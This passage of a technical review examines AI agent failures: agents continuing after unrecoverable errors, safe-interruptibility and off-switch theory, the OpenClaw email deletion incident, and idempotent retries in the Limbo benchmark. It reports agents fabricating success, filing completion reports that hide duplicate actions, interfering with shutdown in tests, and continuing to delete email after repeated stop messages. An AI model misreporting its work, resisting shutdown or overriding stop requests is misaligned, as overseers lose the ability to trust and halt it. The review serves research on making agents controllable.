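Smith (2024) pointed out that Exponent's analysis is part of a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients include Cruise and General Motors. This conflict of interest matters most in deciding who was to blame for the initial impact. Exponent attributed the impact to the human driver having thrown the woman into the taxi's path, whereas *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid hitting her. The finding that the car then chose the wrong maneuver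 is unfavorable to Cruise, so the conflict gives less reason to doubt it.

### What coding agents do instead of stopping

Zhao and colleagues studied how often agents stop once a task has gone wrong. They analyzed 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three harnesses. For the 1,184 runs that failed, human annotators revised a language model's draft labels to mark three moments: the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (about step 12), and the first visible sign of failure (about step 16). Half of the failed runs went on for 27 steps or more.

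The researchers call a run unrecoverable after the second of these points, but they mean only that they saw no recovery, and a better agent might have managed one. They then classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did afterwards:

| What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after that point | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
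| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the error became unrecoverable. Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, which is higher than the figure in the last row because fabrication also occurred alongside other behavior. Of this fabrication, 84% began at or after the point where the error became unrecoverable.

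The 82% of agents that continued often had no visible sign of failure yet, so these figures don't mean that all of them knew they should stop and refused. Some of the checks may also have been worthwhile, since an agent that can't finish a task still has to find out what to tell its user. The agents that repaired the wrong problem are more worrying, because they recognized that something was wrong but then made a long series of changes based on a mistaken diagnosis.

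The setting may have encouraged the agents to carry on, because Terminal-Bench scores only the final state of a disposable test environment, and a failing agent loses nothing by trying again. Agents may be more cautious with a live database. On the other hand, the study left out runs that timed out or broke off, and in some of these the agent may never have stopped. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

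A rule of halting at the first error would have ended 71% of the successful runs before they succeeded, since those runs recovered from at least one error. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

Software outside the agent could impose a stop, but it would have to detect when one was needed. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of each of 600 runs and judge whether the run had already become unrecoverable. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it detected at most 28.8% of the runs that were already unrecoverable, and it rarely gave advance warning.

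A limit on repair attempts would be simpler because it works even if neither the agent nor a monitor recognizes the failure. Zhao and colleagues recommend a cap because successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. The cap would cut off some slow recoveries that would have succeeded. In a live system, it could also interrupt a migration halfway, so the harness would need a way to bring the work to a safe state before removing the agent's write access.

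## Being stopped from outside: safe interruptibility and the off-switch game

A human may notice that an agent has lost track of a system before the agent does, and try to stop the agent. Theorists have studied when an agent would have a reason to prevent a human from stopping it, mostly for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns more total reward.

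Interruptions can reduce an agent's reward, so it may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which matters more to its owner. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The average reward for a trip outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might learn to disable the stop button. An agent could also learn to seek interruptions, for example if the human always carried it to a place where it earned more. Some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in tests while trying to finish a task, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026).

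### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to keep interruptions out of the task that the agent learns. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one. The scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I determines, from the history *h* of what has happened so far, whether to interrupt. For example, it might equal 1 when a human has pressed the button and 0 otherwise.
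- The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still.
- The number θ_t is the probability that an interruption takes effect at step *t* if the initiation function calls for one.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* is

INT(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

θ is the probability that the agent obeys the button once a human has pressed it. It has to start below 1, because an agent that always stopped on approaching some state would never learn what was there. It also has to rise toward 1 over time. One schedule that works in the proofs is θ_t = 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would have about a 14% chance of ignoring a pressed button after a thousand steps, and still a 7% chance after a million. A smaller c lowers these figures, but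 a button that the agent sometimes ignores is a poor emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

A policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 lets the agent learn to act as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. If V is expected future reward and π* is that best policy, the condition is that

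V(π*) − V(π) → 0

where both values start from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. The agent ends up acting as if no one will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid the button or to seek it.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a task that has two states. In state 1, action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1, while action *a* earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, *a* earns 1, but an interruption makes the agent take *b*, which earns 0. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

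Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 and choosing *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so *a* is better. If interruptions take effect half the time in state 2, choosing *a* in state 1 earns 1 immediately, an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the next step, and at most 0.5 from all later steps. The total is at most 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so an agent that takes interruptions into account will stay in state 1, where no one interrupts it.

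Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target, where *r* is the reward, *s′* the next state and γ the discount, here 0.5:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), which uses the action that the agent actually takes next.

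Suppose the agent enters state 2 and a human interrupts it. Q-learning still uses the value of *a*, the best action there, which is 2. Its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa uses the value of *b*, the action the interruption made the agent take. Its estimate for entering state 2 therefore falls to 1.75 or less, and it learns to avoid that state. Sarsa can avoid this problem by updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

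Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. They did not know whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Developers mostly use these methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the guarantee does not carry over to current agents. A deployed model with fixed parameters learns nothing lasting from an interruption, but it may still work out during a task that being stopped would keep it from finishing.

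### Several agents learning at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but not when Bob's car is so close that braking might cause a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely because this keeps Adam from braking. If it then snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't brake safely, even though his own car would obey him.

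The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a different definition. Theirs requires that the agents keep trying every action in every state, and that θ has no effect on how an agent updates its estimates, given the current estimates, state and action. Q-learning agents meet this definition if each sees the others' actions, but not if each sees only its own. In the counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if their choices match. Interruptions make the first agent choose 0 and the second choose 1. The first agent finds that 0 rarely earns the reward, and can't tell that interruptions are the reason.

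The proposed fix is to tell every agent when an interruption has affected any of them, and to leave those steps out of the learning. Orseau and Armstrong warned that discarding data can bias what an agent learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding these steps causes no bias in their model, because the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on where the step leads. Their proofs cover agents that store their estimates in tables, but not agents that use neural networks.

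### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a reason to resist being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that give an agent a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot tries to maximize value for a human but is unsure of the value, U, of a proposed action to her. The robot can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

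The game is about uncertainty over what the human wants, but the same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about the state of a system if the human can find out the truth. Suppose the agent in the running example is considering whether to send the charge again after the timeout. Sending it is worth +10 if the first charge never executed, which has a probability of 0.6, and −20 if it did, which has a probability of 0.4. (This ignores the possibility that the charge is still in flight.)

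| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always decides correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs a quarter of the time | 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−20) | 2.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices. With a human who always decides correctly,

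Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

In the example, this is 6, the smaller of 6 and 8. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gets free information about U from the human's decision, and free information can't reduce the expected value of a good decision.

This argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching off. The human must also know something the agent doesn't. If she had only the agent's evidence about the charge, she would also value sending it again at −2 and would refuse, so deferring would be worth 0, the same as switching off.

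### Humans who err and agents with the wrong beliefs

People don't always decide correctly. If the human errs with probability e, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 14e, so it beats switching off as long as e is below about 43%. But a more confident agent tolerates less error. If it is certain that the charge is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring to someone who errs a quarter of the time is worth only 7.5, so the agent will bypass her.

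Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication, and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also analyze a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[dπ_H/dU] − |μ| P(C)

where π_H is the probability that the human allows the action and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is what her overruling would cost if it had nothing to do with U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

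Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced less value when it was more uncertain than its evidence justified, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The researchers also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

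The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in the agent's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A similar error can occur in the charge example if the agent gives no probability to the first charge having executed. It is then certain that sending the charge again is worth +10, when doing so is really worth −2. Because it is certain, it will bypass a fallible human in the kind of case where human intervention is most needed.

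Carey replies that obedience should rest on something smaller that engineers can check, such as one verified module, instead of on the agent's whole set of beliefs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes replacing a single objective with separate ones in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions for an agent based on the uncertainty approach to shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human observes. The second condition would often fail in practice.

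Even a perfectly rational human may not be the right one to decide if the agent has information that she lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Their values are:

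| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in their best joint strategy, the agent bypasses the user half the time.

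The agent could always defer if it could tell the user everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that, under the best strategy, allowing partial communication sometimes makes the agent defer less, and so can giving the user more information. They also note that the original result assumes that taking up human attention has no downside. In the charge example, if asking reduced the value of the outcome by more than 6, the agent would do better to switch itself off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to multi-step tasks, in which the agent learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone.

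### Interruption halfway through a change

Both theories are about whether an agent lets a human stop it, and neither covers how stopping affects the system the agent was changing. Orseau and Armstrong judge an interruption by its effect on what the agent learns. In the off-switch game, switching off is worth 0 because the human decides before the action begins. An agent could satisfy both theories and still stop after charging a customer but before updating the customer's record.

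The more damage a stop would do, the more reason an agent has to resist it, and a half-finished change can remove the incentive to defer altogether. Suppose an agent is halfway through migrating a database, and leaving it half-migrated is worth −15. Finishing is worth +10 or −20, with the same probabilities as before, so finishing without asking is still worth −2. Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is better, at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0. But deferring to one who errs a quarter of the time is now worth −4.25, so the agent would do better to finish without asking her.

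Orseau and Armstrong mention a version of this problem in their conclusion. An agent that knows it will be interrupted, for example at 2 a.m. every night, should prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm. They thought this might need "a completely different solution".

A signal from a keyboard or disk can interrupt a program between almost any two instructions, so programmers have long had partial solutions to badly timed interruptions. A critical section is a stretch of code that other code must not disturb partway through, such as one that takes money from one account and adds it to another. On a machine with one processor, the operating system can protect the section by masking interrupts, which makes the processor hold them back until the section ends. A program can also look for stop requests only at checkpoints, which here means points where its work is consistent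 and it can stop safely.

In the running example, the harness could treat the charge and the update to the record as one critical section, and check for a stop request before the charge and after the update. A migration could convert 100 records at a time, with a checkpoint after each batch, if the application could read both formats. But if the charge times out, its outcome is unknown, so the agent doesn't know what to write in the record and can't finish the section correctly. The harness then needs another way to reach a safe state.

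Letting an agent postpone a stop is dangerous because the agent may be wrong about what it is doing. The Gemini CLI agent could have called its file move a critical section, and a user who tried to interrupt it would have had to wait while the files were lost. Like the warehouse robot, an agent that learns from rewards might also learn to spend more time where no one can interrupt it, in this case in critical sections.

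Developers should therefore define the critical sections in advance, keep them short and have the harness enforce a time limit. Ordinary computers already work this way. Processors have non-maskable interrupts, which programs can't block, for emergencies such as memory faults. On Linux, a program can respond to the signal SIGTERM by cleaning up before it exits, but it can't block SIGKILL. Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, normally sends SIGTERM first, then SIGKILL ten seconds later if the program is still running. SIGKILL may leave a change half finished, but it stops the program even when the program's own shutdown logic has failed.

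### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email, and it carried on. People can control OpenClaw through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that the harness shortened the earlier conversation to make room for more text, a process called compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

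Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. She later called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

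The software explains at least part of this. OpenClaw aborts a run when it receives one of a list of exact phrases, and treats other messages as ordinary text for the model. Test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026), which suggests that at least two of Yue's messages had not counted as stop commands. The phrase still has to be the whole message. This prevents a remark such as "stop by the shop" from aborting a run, but "stop deleting my email" is not on the list and would not abort one either.

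According to OpenClaw's *Command queue* documentation, an ordinary message now reaches the model by default after any running tools have finished and before its next decision. This works like a checkpoint, except that the model decides whether to stop. An interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme replaces the agent's policy, whereas a chat message is only another input to that policy.

The instruction to wait for approval had the same weakness, because it too was only text for the model. If the harness had given the agent read-only access to the inbox, compaction could not have removed that limit. Even with the abort command, users still rely on the agent to end a process running in the background. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises them to ask the agent to kill it.

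*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 695 incidents and concludes that what a user can stop or undo depends on the agent's setup as well as on the model. It separates cases where no one intervened in time from cases where the intervention failed. Yue did intervene, but her messages gave her no direct control over the agent.

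## Checking what happened and retrying

The usual advice for an agent that doesn't know whether an action took effect is to check the system's state and repeat the action only if the effect is missing. In the running example, the agent would list the customer's charges after the timeout and resend the charge only if none matched.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds this advice into a wrapper around the agent's tools. If a call clearly succeeds or clearly fails, the wrapper passes the result on. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then checks the postcondition. It reports success if the check returns true, sends the call again if it returns false, and waits longer if the answer is still unknown.

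The researchers tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on two tasks. One was activating a customer's account, which included sending a single welcome message, and the other was recording an invoice. In the tests with the most faults, agents without the wrapper duplicated an action in 72% of runs on the first task and 76% on the second, compared with 20% on both for agents with it. This comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers had told the other agents to retry without checking. Retrying can fix a real failure, but it also creates another chance for something to go wrong. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, completing 80% of tasks and duplicating an action in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28%.

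Reading back works well when the action has already finished and the query returns current data. Li found that strong models, told to do everything exactly once, duplicated only 0.5% of writes that had executed but whose reply was lost. The same models duplicated more than half of the writes that were still in flight when they checked.

### Outcomes that an agent can't tell apart

The difference comes down to what Li calls observation equivalence, where two outcomes produce the same response, and the same result for every query until the request's effect becomes visible. If *s* and *s′* are the two outcomes and *o* is the response, the first condition is that

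P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

In other words, the response is equally likely either way, so it is no evidence for one outcome over the other.

An up-to-date list of charges will show a charge whose reply got lost, but not one whose request is still in transit. If the service also takes time λ to show changes, a query at time *t* shows only what had happened by *t* − λ.

### Why checks alone are not enough

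Li proved that no amount of checking solves this problem if there is no known limit on how long a request can stay in flight. Suppose the charge has no idempotency key, so every request that arrives creates a new charge, and the agent's request times out at time t₀. In one possible world the request never executes, and in another it executes after a delay, at t₀ + δ.

Suppose also that the agent decides what to do only from what it observes, and that in the first world it always finishes the task within some time T of the timeout. Then:

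1. In the first world, the customer will never pay unless the agent sends the charge again. The agent always finishes by t₀ + T, so it must send the charge again by then.
2. In the second world, no query shows the original charge before t₀ + δ + λ. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds up to the moment when it resends.
3. The agent's decisions depend only on what it has seen, so it resends in the second world too.
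4. The original request then executes at t₀ + δ, and the customer pays twice.

For example, if an agent always finishes within 30 minutes and new charges take two minutes to appear, any request delayed by more than 32 minutes leads to a double charge. Checking every second during those 30 minutes or using a more intelligent model would not help, because every check returns the same answer whether the request was lost or delayed.

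The proof assumes that the agent always finishes the task in the first world. An agent that is willing to leave the charge unsent, or to ask someone who can find out whether it went through, can avoid duplicating it. The proof also assumes that the delay has no known limit. If the service guarantees that every request executes within a time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, when a query will show whether the request executed. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

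### Why one idempotency key is enough

The other option is to make repeating a request harmless. An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver carries it out at most once. Birrell and Nelson's call identifiers served much the same purpose in 1984.

Li's second proof assumes that the service executes each key at most once, answers a repeated request with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. Every copy carries that key, including the original still in flight and any copy that the network delivers twice, so at most one can take effect. At least one does, because the agent keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgment. The action therefore happens exactly once, whichever of Li's five outcomes was the true one.

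The agent can retry safely without finding out what happened to the first request, but only if that request included the key. A key added only to the retry doesn't let the service recognize the original. The service must also still have the key stored, and its acknowledgment must mean that the action took effect. Services don't always meet these last two conditions.

### How payment services implement keys

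Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for a web standard, describe what a server should do with a key:

- If the key is new, the server processes the request.
- If it has already finished a request with that key, it returns the earlier result.
- If it is still working on that request, it returns a conflict error (HTTP status 409), and the sender can try again later.
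- If the key is the same but the contents of the request have changed, it returns a different error (status 422). To detect this, the server can store a fingerprint of the contents, such as a checksum.

The payment company Stripe does roughly this, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If Stripe starts carrying out the first request with a given key, it saves the response and returns it for any repeat. If it rejects the request before starting, for example because a field is invalid, it doesn't save the response, so the sender can correct the mistake and try again.

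Stripe returns an error when a request reuses a key with different contents, which is safer than guessing which version the sender wanted. Until 2015, it returned this error only if someone reused a key for a different type of request, according to Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). Language models may trigger the error by rewording a description or an email when they write a tool call again. A harness can avoid this by storing the original request and resending it unchanged.

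Keys also expire. Stripe may delete one after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key can create a second charge. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises retrying only within the first 24 hours. After that, it advises looking up what happened instead of sending the request again with the old key or a new one. An agent that resumes a task after a weekend can easily get this wrong. Adyen, a Dutch payment company, keeps keys longer, for at least seven days, according to its *API idempotency*, and Cash App keeps stored responses for at least 30 days. Amazon Pay's *冪等*, the Japanese page on idempotency, says that the service keeps keys indefinitely.

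A key may also work only within one region. Retrying a Cash App payment through a different region creates a second payment, even with the same key. Similarly, using the same key in two regions of Amazon's cloud starts a server in each, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*.

Stripe's treatment of server errors shows how Li's simple policy can fail. In the first version of its programming interface, Stripe saves a general server error (status 500) like any other response, even though the charge may have gone through. An agent that resends the request with the same key will keep getting that error instead of an acknowledgment, even if Stripe later repairs the operation, so the agent has to look for the charge. Stripe suggests attaching an identifier from the sender's own records, such as an invoice number, to make the charge recognizable. In the second version,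 Stripe tries to finish the failed work when it receives the retry, and returns an updated response.

Stripe recommends using a long random string as the key, or something derived from the object concerned, such as a shopping cart's ID. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls* calculates its keys from the agent, the action, the action's contents and a rounded time. If the harness crashed and recalculated the key an hour later, it could get a different one and lose the protection against duplicates. The harness can avoid this by saving the key before it sends the first request.

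### Testing agents in Limbo

Li used a benchmark called Limbo to test how agents behave under these conditions. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In the standard version, only billing and one of the social media platforms accept idempotency keys. The agents carried out everyday office tasks, such as charging several customers and emailing the finance team. They could wait, which advanced a simulated clock, or ask a simulated human operator. The operator answered after 15 minutes and knew what had happened to any write that had returned an error.

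Limbo has twelve kinds of fault, seven of them ambiguous. Four of the seven are timeouts, in which the write never executes, executes but the reply is lost, executes 90 seconds later, or executes after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. Two are server errors, one where the write executed and one where it didn't. In the seventh, a batch stops halfway. Another fault, redelivery, makes a write arrive twice without any error. The last four faults, such as a renamed field, produce unambiguous errors.

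The study covered nine models and 25,930 episodes. The table shows how often agents duplicated a write in the main experiment. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| What happened | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, but the write had executed | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, but the write had executed | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, and the write executed 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
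| The write arrived twice | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models nearly always checked after a timeout, which protected them from repeating a write that had already executed. They also finished the task when the write had not executed. Across all models, agents completed 99% of the tasks in which the write had never executed and created duplicates in only 0.6%.

In one late-commit episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The request to publish timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, published it again, checked that it was there and reported the task as completed. The first request then took effect ninety seconds after it was sent, leaving two announcements on LinkedIn.

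Agents that waited before retrying did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late write duplicated it. Most had waited for the documented lag in the service's listing, but they counted from the timeout, when the write had not yet happened. Of the 84 episodes where agents never sent the write again, 99% ended with it done exactly once. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplication rate for late writes, at 25%, while the other stronger models duplicated 46% to 72%.

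Checking after an error can't prevent duplicates caused by redelivery, because the agent sees only a success message, and the duplicate already exists by the time it could check. Only a key on the original request prevents them, which explains why all eight models had nearly the same duplicate rate.

Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates was due to the model, the tool contract (what each service guarantees about a call) and the harness:

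| Type of fault | Model | Contract | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate check reveals what happened | 53% | 30% | 18% |
| An immediate check can't reveal it | 8% | 81% | 10% |

A better model therefore helps a lot with the first type and very little with the second. Li decided to separate the two types only after planning the study, so the split is exploratory, but it is what one would expect from the two proofs. The exact shares depend on the models and services Li chose.

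In a separate experiment with three commercial harnesses and a minimal one, the harness accounted for 3% of the variation in the first type and 0% in the second. But a harness can still matter. When Li added a layer that automatically retried failed calls, as many software libraries do, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The layer had duplicated the write before the model saw any error.

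Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Removing this sentence raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late writes. Most users wouldn't think to add such a sentence. Agents also showed no sign of being more careful with irreversible writes, such as emails. They re-sent these without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes, a difference that may be due to chance.

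### Waiting compared with keys

Li's first proof suggests waiting out the delay, and another experiment measured how well this works. The harness blocked any retry until a set time after the original request and then checked for the effect. Delayed writes always took effect after 90 seconds in one version, while the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The first two columns of figures show how often everything happened exactly once.

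| Policy | Fixed delay | Variable delay | Average time per task, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known. Waiting just two minutes reached 99% with the fixed delay, better than agents did with keys, but with the variable delay, even an hour's wait did worse than using keys for under a minute. Li chose the distribution of delays, so the percentages would be different for a real service, but any finite wait leaves some risk if the delay has no limit.

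Keys greatly reduced duplicates, even though Li didn't tell agents to do anything else differently. When every write accepted a key, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late writes and from 74% to 7% for redelivery.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. In 432 cases, an agent resent a late write with its original key, and none led to a duplicate, as the second proof predicts. In 56 cases, the first request had carried no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both the original write and the retry took effect. A harness can prevent this by choosing one key for each intended action and replacing any other key that the model supplies.

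Without keys, no software on the agent's side can solve the problem completely. Li tested an idealized version that could see requests still in flight, which a real client can't do. It reached only 87% across all faults, mostly because it couldn't stop a write from arriving twice.

### When a check or a safeguard makes things worse

In some of Li's results, agents were less safe when they had more ways to check. For writes that create a new effect each time, the stronger models duplicated 13% of them with no way to check, 28% when they could query an up-to-date record, and 31% when the record lagged behind. With nothing to query, they asked the human operator in 87% of cases. When they could query, they did so and trusted an empty result, even though it couldn't show a request that hadn't executed yet.

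This suggests that a tool's description should warn that an empty result does not rule out a pending request. It doesn't show that services should remove their queries, because only one kind of write in Limbo, posting to X, had no query, and other differences may have contributed. The operator also always knew the answer, whereas a real colleague often won't.

The second surprise came from a guard that Li added to the harness. The guard attached keys where services accepted them, checked before letting a write through again, and blocked repeats it could not check. It also told the model when an outcome was unknown and said it would check before any identical retry. With the guard, the weakest model in this experiment did everything exactly once in 76% of episodes, up from 59%. But GPT-6 Sol got worse at handling late writes. It asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, checked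 and retried in 88% instead of 59%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. It seems to have relied on the guard's check, which was no better than the model's own at detecting a request in flight. Li recommends that a guard attach keys silently, or tell the model that an outcome is uncertain without implying that the guard will resolve it.

When an agent duplicated an operation, such as a charge, its final report usually gave the user no reason to check for it. The form that agents filled in at the end had a field for operations they were unsure about. In 80% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent left this field empty and reported the task as completed.

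### Other tests of the same problem

Li also ran a version of the wrapper from *Verified Tool Calls*. It made almost no difference to the stronger models, which already checked before retrying, and raised the weakest from 59% to 62%. *Verified Tool Calls* found a large improvement, but it compared the wrapper with agents that were told not to check, so the two results are consistent. Both studies support checking before a retry, and both found duplicates that checking didn't prevent.

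In a benchmark by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, the typical mistake was the opposite one. They gave fifteen open-weight models twelve tasks that involved changing something, such as booking a train or refunding an order. The first attempt at the key step returned an ambiguous status such as "pending". In half of these runs the step had taken effect, and in the other half it hadn't and never would. When the step had taken effect, agents completed 67 of 180 tasks, about the same as the 70 of 180 they completed when the reply was clear. When it hadn't, they completed 14 of 180.

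In 235 of the 310 runs where an agent received the ambiguous status, it neither successfully checked the step nor successfully retried it. In 214 of those 235 runs, the agent submitted its work anyway. Duplicates were much less common. At most 17 of the 157 runs in which the step had taken effect could have included one. A check would always have shown correctly whether the step had taken effect, because no request was still pending.

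Limbo's agents, by contrast, almost always finished the task when a timed-out write had never executed. One reason may be that "pending" sounds positive, while a timeout is clearly an error. Another may be that the models in AGIBenchmark were weaker: three of them completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks even with clear replies. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which reason matters more. Both found that agents often report a task as finished without evidence, whether the action happened twice or not at all.

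Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, judge whether an agent had good grounds to retry, whatever happened afterwards. Let W be the set of everything that may have happened, given the evidence. A retry *a* is justified if

ProtectedReplay(a) ∨ ∀w ∈ W [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

A retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or if, in every possible case, the original request is over and had no effect. An empty list of charges does not establish either condition. RetryBench counts an unjustified retry as a mistake even if it does no harm, unlike UndoBench, which tests how agents recover from faults at different stages of a task.

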